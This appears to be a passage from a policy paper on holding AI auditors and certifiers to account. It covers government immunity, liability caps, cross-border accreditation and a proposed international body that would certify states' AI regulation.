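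The Court ruled unanimously for the government. Americans can sue the federal government for negligence only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress excluded decisions that involve policy judgement. The Court wrote that the regulator's duty was "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it", and held that the exclusion covered both the choice to rely on spot-checks and how inspectors carried them out on particular planes.

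*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limits this protection. A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. The Court let the claim proceed because an official has no policy judgement to exercise when a rule prescribes exactly what to do.

Together, these cases show that lawmakers can make a licensing agency answerable by giving it precise duties. If Congress told CAISI, the federal centre that would license IVOs, to consider whether an applicant is competent, *Varig* would probably protect even a poor decision. If Congress told it to refuse any applicant that had not passed a proficiency test, and CAISI licensed one anyway, *Berkovitz* might let an injured person sue. Precise duties also make an agency slower to adapt, which matters in a field whose methods change every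 few months.

California's Government Code makes public bodies immune from claims over decisions to issue or revoke a licence or similar approval, and over negligent inspections. They can still be liable for breaching a mandatory duty meant to prevent the kind of injury in question. SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria but leaves most of their content to the agency's judgement, so our applicant would have little chance of recovering from the state.

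A different result is possible in France, at least in principle. In 2019 an administrative court in Montreuil found that the health agency had been too slow to act on warnings about PIP between April and December 2009. The woman who had sued still lost, because she had received her implants years before that delay.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf, under an arrangement that Congress had encouraged.

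The FAA let Boeing's own employees do the checking, which was a more extreme delegation than hiring an independent certifier. A US House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of these employees who answered an internal Boeing survey perceived potential undue pressure. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development without ensuring that everyone at the FAA who needed to know understood the change. The agency could still legally refuse approval, but it could not use that power sensibly without the information.

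Victims' relatives received most of their compensation from Boeing. The company accepted liability for compensatory damages over the second crash, and its 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors included a $500 million fund for victims' families. Prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA, so they treated the regulator as a victim. In late 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and barred companies from interfering with those employees' work.

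*Varig* would be a serious obstacle to anyone suing the FAA over how much it delegated. Congress did impose some political accountability by holding hearings and rewriting the law, but only after 346 people had died. A biased hiring tool is unlikely to prompt a congressional investigation, so job applicants would depend much more on the ordinary courts.

### How much public power a private body may hold

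The US Constitution limits what the government can delegate to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the coal industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it accepted a revised system in which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them.

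The Court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private nonprofit company estimates how much the country's telephone and internet subsidies will cost, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the charge that telecoms companies pay. The Court found, by six votes to three, no unlawful delegation, because the company only advises the Commission, which makes the decisions.

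On the same day, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the Court upheld the way members are appointed to a panel of experts whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments health insurers must cover without charge. It did so because the health secretary can remove the members and review their recommendations before they take effect. The panel is part of the federal government, so the case did not directly concern private power, but it suggests that outside experts can have a great deal of influence if an accountable official can overrule them.

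The Great American AI Act draft would probably pass this test because only the federal or state attorneys general could sue for penalties. IVOs could refer violations to the attorney general, and would have to if they found an imminent catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A law that banned a model whenever an IVO refused to approve it, with no appeal to CAISI, would be less likely to pass the test.

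The first version of SB 813 went further than the federal draft, because private bodies' certificates would have determined whether an injured person could recover damages. The campaign groups that opposed the liability shield also objected that the bill privatised regulatory authority with too little direction from the legislature. The federal rules on delegation apply to Congress, not state legislatures, so a challenger would have had to rely mainly on California's own constitution or the guarantee of due process.

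These rulings concern who has the power to decide, but they don't ensure that anyone uses it well. An agency with three employees could lawfully approve every IVO recommendation without reading it. The FAA had full authority over Boeing's certification work and still missed important safety problems.

### Lending credibility while disclaiming endorsement

When California publishes its criteria for IVOs, it must state that it does not endorse any AI system. The June version of SB 813, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, contained much the same disclaimer for its proposed standards.

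The disclaimer is accurate, because nobody at the agency will have examined A's tool. But designating C is meant to make people trust C's findings more than an undesignated auditor's, so the scheme would be pointless if the disclaimer persuaded everyone to ignore the designation. SB 813 also gives certain audits weight in court, which is hard to reconcile with the state having no view of their value.

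American securities law handles a similar problem more carefully. A company that offers shares to the public must state on the front of its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not approved or disapproved the shares, and that saying otherwise is a crime. Investors see this notice on the document the company uses to persuade them. California's disclaimer only has to appear on the agency's website, which B has no particular reason to visit.

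The agency could fix much of this by requiring IVOs to print a sentence on every report, such as "California has assessed this auditor's qualifications but has not examined this product." It could also forbid A to use the state's name in advertising. Readers would still take some comfort from the designation, which is reasonable if the agency has really checked C's competence.

After the 2008 crisis, Congress tried to undo the official status that had made credit ratings so influential. The Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules and find other measures of risk. A state that is unwilling to supervise certifiers properly could likewise give their certificates no legal effect from the start.

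### Remedies for a wrong certificate

The rejected applicant wants compensation and perhaps another chance at the job. Few remedies provide that and also get someone to find and correct the fault, which future applicants need.

| Remedy | Compensates the applicant | Helps find or prevent other wrong certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checking a sample | No | Yes, if the checker can run new tests |
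| Publishing reasons | No, but gives her evidence | Yes, if outsiders read them |
| Appeals | Only if she has a right to use them | Sometimes |
| Insurance | Yes, once someone is liable | Perhaps, through premiums and conditions |
| Certifier liability | Yes | Yes, if claims are likely to succeed |
| Revoking the designation | No | Yes, but usually late |

Re-checking has the best evidence behind it, since surprise checks were part of the package that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the federal draft would similarly let CAISI order extra audits to validate earlier findings, including after a serious incident. IVOs might also have to file a supplementary report when new information cast doubt on a favourable finding. This improves on a certificate that stays valid until its expiry date, but an IVO may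 be slow to find fault with its own work, so CAISI should preferably give the second audit to someone else.

Published reasons would help the applicant more than a logo does. Kalkar and colleagues propose a public statement for each evaluation that gives what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limitations. If the company needed to take corrective action, regulators and courts would get the full report. If C disclosed in its statement that it had not tested career breaks, B would have a reason to ask A about them before buying, and the applicant's lawyer would know to investigate them.

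Their proposals on appeals mainly benefit the company. An arbitration authority would settle disputes between an IVO and a company over access to information, and a panel of other IVOs would give a second opinion on contested findings. After A corrected a fault, the original IVO would retest, including for new problems caused by the correction. The AI Act similarly requires a procedure for appealing against notified bodies' decisions. Companies do need protection from mistaken refusals, but A will never appeal against an undeserved pass. Letting applicants' organisations request a second opinion when they have some evidence of harm would correct this imbalance at modest cost.

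Insurance matters because the company at fault may have no money left, as the women with PIP implants discovered. PIP's own policy covered only implants fitted in France. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent this restriction, so a German patient could not rely on EU law to claim from the insurer. Under the AI Act, notified bodies must carry suitable liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. SB 813 has no such requirement for IVOs, though the agency may be able to add one to its criteria. An insurer might also refuse to cover a certifier that never makes surprise checks, but it would need several years of claims before it could price the risk well.

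Liability gives the certifier a direct reason to be thorough. Suppose better tests would cost C $20,000 per tool and reduce its chance of missing a serious bias from 30% to 10%. If one tool in five is biased, and each bias C misses costs applicants $1 million, the average harm that the tests prevent is

0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) × $1,000,000 = $40,000

The tests are therefore worth doing. If C had to pay for all the harm, it would save $40,000 in damages by spending $20,000, so it would run them. If only one-fifth of the harm led to a successful claim, C would save $8,000 and would have a financial reason to skip them. With the immunity in the federal draft, it would save nothing. This makes the immunity hard to defend, because the draft also relies on IVOs to judge whether developers' precautions are adequate.

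Its supporters could reasonably answer that nobody would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. Credit rating agencies did something similar in July 2010, just after the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to liability for ratings quoted in the official documents for new securities. They refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Some issuers of asset-backed securities had to include ratings, so they could no longer sell to the public. The SEC waived the requirement within days.

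A cap on damages would address this worry better than immunity. C might be liable for careless work up to a fixed sum or a multiple of its fee, and have to insure itself for that amount. Someone with a larger loss would still have a claim against A or B. The cap should not apply if C knowingly issued a false finding. A careful certifier would still pay little, because the applicant would have to prove carelessness, not just that the certificate was wrong.

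Revoking C's approval protects future buyers, but the state first has to learn about the failure. Connecticut's pilot sensibly lets the commissioner remove an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. One unlucky result would not be enough, but omitting mothers from a hiring test probably would be, if the state had approved C to check for discrimination. California's law has no equivalent ground for removal.

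## Oversight and recognition across borders

Licences and liability rules mostly apply within one country, but software can be sold across borders. Suppose C, a British certifier, has passed A's ranking tool for office jobs in Britain, and A now wants to sell it to employers in Berlin and Chicago.

### Why a certificate loses value abroad

The Chicago employer will probably ask whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule, an American convention that C may have had no reason to apply. The Berlin employer will want a tool that complies with the EU's AI Act, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish that. CEPA, a think tank, says the international standard covers the general management of AI, while the new European one covers specific legal duties, so they overlap but aren't interchangeable. It expects companies to adopt both, which will be harder for small ones. A single worldwide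 standard would be difficult to write. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, says the usual procedures for writing standards work poorly for questions of value, such as fairness, when legal systems differ.

Even if two countries have the same requirements, one may not trust the other's certifiers. German authorities can't withdraw a British certifier's accreditation, and they might suspect British authorities of going easy on a certifier that helps exporters. Under the AI Act, a certifier from outside the EU can do a notified body's work only if its country has an agreement with the EU.

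With frontier models, secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than distrust. A foreign assessor with employee-like access could learn how a company trains its models, and the company's government may not want another government to find out. Military uses are even more closed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often don't publish the rules they apply there. When nothing is published, outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist.

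### How accreditors recognise one another

Accreditors deal with distrust by inspecting each other. For D, the accreditor that approved C, the process works roughly like this:

1. D applies to its regional association of accreditors for recognition in a particular kind of work, such as approving certifiers of management systems.
2. A team from other countries' accreditors reads D's files, visits its offices and watches its assessors at work.
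3. D corrects any failings, and the association decides whether to admit it. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation, for example, grants recognition only after a successful peer evaluation (APAC (2023) describes the rule).
4. D signs the arrangement, and the other signatories agree to treat its accreditations as being as reliable as their own.
5. A new team returns within four years.

D's foreign peers are one step further from A's tool than D is, and there are fairly few of them. APAC (2026) counted 222 evaluators and technical experts in September 2025 across all its members and every kind of accreditation, from medical laboratories to food safety. Presumably few of them know much about AI.

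Until 2026, one worldwide organisation ran the arrangement for laboratories and another, the IAF, ran the one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both on 1 January 2026. It brings together accreditors and other interested organisations from 142 countries, according to UKAS (2026). Under Global ACI's *Approved Resolutions* (2025), regional associations remain responsible for evaluating their members and use the old organisations' rules until the new rules are ready.

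None of this obliges a government to accept a foreign certificate. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) contains a model clause for regulators that requires certificates to come from a certifier whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". The clause has legal force only if a regulator puts it into its rules or a buyer puts it into a contract.

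European accreditors were wary of the new body. Their association, the EA, voted to apply in September 2025, but members wanted a guarantee that they would never have to break national or regional law (EA, 2025). Global ACI's members were due to vote on 18 June 2026 on a revised constitution that gave national law precedence (EA, 2026). In April, Germany's accreditor was still attending meetings as an observer (DAkkS, 2026).

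### Whether AI certificates are covered

The words "standard and scope" in the model clause are important for AI. The arrangement has five levels, and A's certificate would need all of them:

| Level | What it covers | For A's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The standard for accreditors | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| 2 | The kind of work | Certifying management systems |
| 3 | The general standard for certifiers | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
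| 4 | Extra requirements for certifiers in one field | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| 5 | The standard the client has to meet | ISO/IEC 42001 |

According to IAF's *MLA Member List* (2025), if an accreditor has recognition for levels 2 and 3, certificates issued under it are "equally reliable", because the certifiers follow the same standard. If it also has recognition for levels 4 and 5, the certificates are "equivalent", because the clients also meet the same standard.

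The worldwide arrangement only partly covered AI certification at the end of 2024. It covered management system certification in general, but IAF's *Annex 1* lists neither AI standard at levels 4 and 5. Global ACI took over the IAF's scopes, and it is unclear whether it has added AI since. The Asia-Pacific association acted sooner and had endorsed both standards by September 2025 (APAC (2025)). But each accreditor still needs its own recognition, and ANAB's *International Recognition*, which lists the American accreditor's recognised scopes, doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001.

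This kind of gap can last for years. ISO published a standard on preventing bribery in 2016, but according to IAF's *GA Resolutions*, 24 accreditors, including ANAB and UKAS, gained worldwide recognition for it only between the 2024 and 2025 assemblies.

Certifiers can work around the gap by getting accredited in several countries. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it now had American, British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that no single accreditation was enough for customers and regulators everywhere.

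### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a far more ambitious plan, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that a state regulates civilian AI properly. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others were at universities or research institutes.

States would first have to agree on minimum standards. The IAIO would then check whether each state had written them into law and could enforce them. It would probably assess results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it judges countries' defences against money laundering on 11 outcomes.

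In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified state would have to license three things:

- the development and release of any model that takes more than a set amount of computing to train, for example 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train models above a computing threshold
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies

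Certified states would refuse to import products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified states.

The plan has a clever way to get states to enforce these bans. A state that punishes a rule-breaker usually loses some trade, so each state hopes another will do it. Under the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. A state that kept trading with a rule-breaker would risk losing its own access to the market.

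Trager and colleagues admit that the scheme could also unravel. Suppose 80% of a country's AI exports go to certified states, including 50% to the largest of those markets. If that market leaves the scheme, the remaining members can threaten only 30% of the country's exports, and the country may leave too.

They also cite a study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but states may simply be more willing to sign trade rules that they already meant to follow.

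Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would spare them the cost of building an agency. Rich states with leading AI companies would presumably use their own regulators, so no international inspector would need to enter those companies' offices. That makes the plan easier for such states to accept, but the IAIO would often rely on a government's account of its own companies.

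### What ICAO audits, and what follows a poor result

Trager and colleagues based the plan partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO audits how those states oversee aviation, but doesn't certify airlines or aircraft.

According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*, the audits assess whether a state has put eight "critical elements" of safety oversight into practice. Five cover the means to regulate: basic legislation, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three cover how the state uses them, through licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems.

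States get a percentage score for how much they have implemented. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2024) reports global figures for 2023 of only about 65% for both airports and air navigation services. Yet 2023 was an exceptionally safe year for airline passengers, so a low score at best roughly indicates danger.

If an audit finds that a state can't properly oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". Nine were unresolved in 2024, affecting six states. ICAO can publicise the problem and organise help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, for instance, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. But ICAO can't ground a plane, so the practical penalty depends on other countries.

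Thailand's case shows how much regulators' responses can vary. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines in early 2015 after Thailand did poorly in an audit, and ICAO publicly declared a significant safety concern that June. The American regulator, the FAA, downgraded Thailand in December, which stopped its airlines from starting new services to the United States. The EU considered the matter the same month and banned no Thai airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

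A good audit result also has limits. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported that an ICAO audit of the FAA had found no significant safety concerns, at a time when lawmakers were criticising the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The finding and the criticism could both be right, because a regulator can have good laws, staff and procedures and still miss a dangerous flaw in one aircraft, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. An IAIO certificate would have the same weakness, since a well-run licensing system can still license a dangerous model.

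### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation had common standards long before anyone audited states against them. Governments signed the convention that created ICAO in 1944, and regular audits of every member began in 1999. No comparable agreement exists on how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on a consensus about minimum standards, but reaching that consensus is the hardest part, and they leave it undone.

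AI is also harder to check than aircraft. An airliner that lands in Chicago has a registration mark that identifies the responsible state. Country A's AI tool arrives over the internet and may run on a model from a third country. The import ban, read literally, would cover a car whose engineers had used an AI assistant from an uncertified state, but customs officers could not detect that by looking at the car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is difficult to control. Much of their plan depends on computing power because chips and data centres are easier to count.

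Computing thresholds go out of date, however. If a company discovers a training method that is ten times as efficient, it can use 10²³ operations to build a model that used to need 10²⁴, and the model no longer needs a licence. To lower the threshold in time, the IAIO would have to know about the discovery, which the company and its government would have strong reasons to hide. A regulator might be able to estimate the improvement without learning the method, by comparing the computing used with the model's test scores. Trager and colleagues also suggest borrowing the precautions that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes with secret intelligence, such as limiting access to a few staff and briefing the director privately. They still expect states to withhold some of the information the organisation would need.

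The lack of consent from leading AI states looks like the most serious problem. Nuclear powers support IAEA inspections partly because they all want to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Leading AI states are competing with one another, and each might see the IAIO as a way for rivals to learn its secrets. Some states are thought to have used the IAEA this way. Leading states would have more control if the IAIO reserved board seats for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA does, or started with a small group of allies. But if a state that produces the best models or chips stays out, cutting off trade with it could hurt the members more than it hurts that state.

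### Private bodies that work in several countries

A private organisation could start sooner, because it doesn't need a treaty. Trager and colleagues see a trade-off: private bodies are faster and more effective, but intergovernmental ones have greater legitimacy. ICANN, the American nonprofit that manages internet domain names, has kept that system working, but some governments complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for responsibly harvested timber, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so that industry can't outvote the others.

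Several countries could also accept the same auditor, each under its own rules, as happened with BSI. No government gives up any power this way, though the auditor has to prove itself repeatedly. Certification schemes run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, avoid some of this repetition because the participating bodies review one another and countries may not need to repeat tests.

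Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They say auditors must be free from political as well as commercial influence. But government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards, and an international scheme would need a way to decide which government has that role.

Their model, the PCAOB, America's overseer of company auditors, has already met this difficulty. For years China refused to let PCAOB inspectors see the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to stop trading in those companies' shares, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. This is good evidence that the threat of losing access to a market can overcome secrecy, which is what Trager and colleagues are counting on. But the PCAOB answered to Washington,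 and the companies accepted that because they wanted American investors. A developer with a huge market at home might not accept an overseer that answers to a foreign government.

A nonprofit for AI would therefore need protection from its most powerful supporter. Trager and colleagues suggest fixed terms and regional quotas for the IAIO's staff, and note that a permanent secretariat independent of the members seems to make international bodies more credible. Spreading the funding would matter at least as much. In 2011 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, lost more than a fifth of its budget when the United States stopped paying its dues, and an AI certifier in that position would hesitate to criticise its main funder. Capping each country's share of the budget would reduce this danger, but might leave the organisation with less money.

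### The network of AI institutes and the UN panel

Governments have also created international bodies for AI, but these don't certify companies or countries. The network of national AI institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members, but not China. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It compares and improves testing methods, partly through joint exercises. It can't enter a company's offices, make it hand over a model or require a member to act on a result. But if its members agree on how to test for a danger, a future certifier would have part of what it needs.

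The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in a yearly report. The report is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and military AI is outside the panel's remit. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. Neither can inspect or punish a state, but in February 2026 the United States still voted against appointing the panel's members, which suggests it might also oppose an organisation with the power to certify countries.

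### Who could hold an international certifier to account

The IAIO might certify a country whose regulator barely looks at the models it licenses, and one of those models might then help somebody attack a hospital abroad. The injured patients could try to sue the developer. They would be much less likely to succeed in suing the IAIO, especially if it were part of the UN. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, a US appeals court held in 2016 that the victims could not sue the UN, because it had immunity.

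Some international organisations have less protection from lawsuits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that an arm of the World Bank had only the immunity of a foreign government, which can sometimes be sued over commercial activities. A private nonprofit would normally have no such immunity, but the patients would still have to show that the nonprofit owed them a duty of care, as they would with any certifier whose certificate they had never seen.

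States have other ways to challenge an international body. ICAO's members can bring a dispute about the aviation convention to its council and then appeal to the International Court of Justice. A state that thinks it was wrongly marked down could use this route. But a state, like a company, won't appeal against a pass it didn't deserve, and its neighbours may not know that anything is wrong.

The neighbours could find out by doing their own checks. The FAA, for example, assesses foreign regulators itself, so it has evidence with which to question ICAO's findings. Without separate checks, nobody outside the IAIO would be well placed to notice its mistakes, though the checks might also make its certificate less desirable, as Trager and colleagues worry. Publishing the IAIO's audits would help too, since researchers and journalists could then compare its findings with what later went wrong.

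### What a state gives up

A state might give up very little legally by accepting the IAIO's findings, because the trade restrictions would come from its own laws, which it could repeal. States already keep a good deal of freedom in aviation. They can notify ICAO that they depart from one of its standards, and they can act without waiting for an audit. Britain, for example, stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in 2015.

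The practical consequences could be much more serious. If an ally lost its certificate, a state would have to stop buying the ally's AI or risk losing its own certificate. A poor country might have to turn down cheap and useful AI because of standards it had little part in writing. Global ACI's arrangement requires far less, and European accreditors still insisted that national law take precedence.

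States would probably want to keep the right to suspend recognition in an emergency and to set stricter requirements at home. Both are reasonable, but a government could also use them to shut out foreign competitors. The IAIO would need some way to make a state justify its extra requirements. Otherwise, A could be certified in London and still be unable to sell in Berlin.
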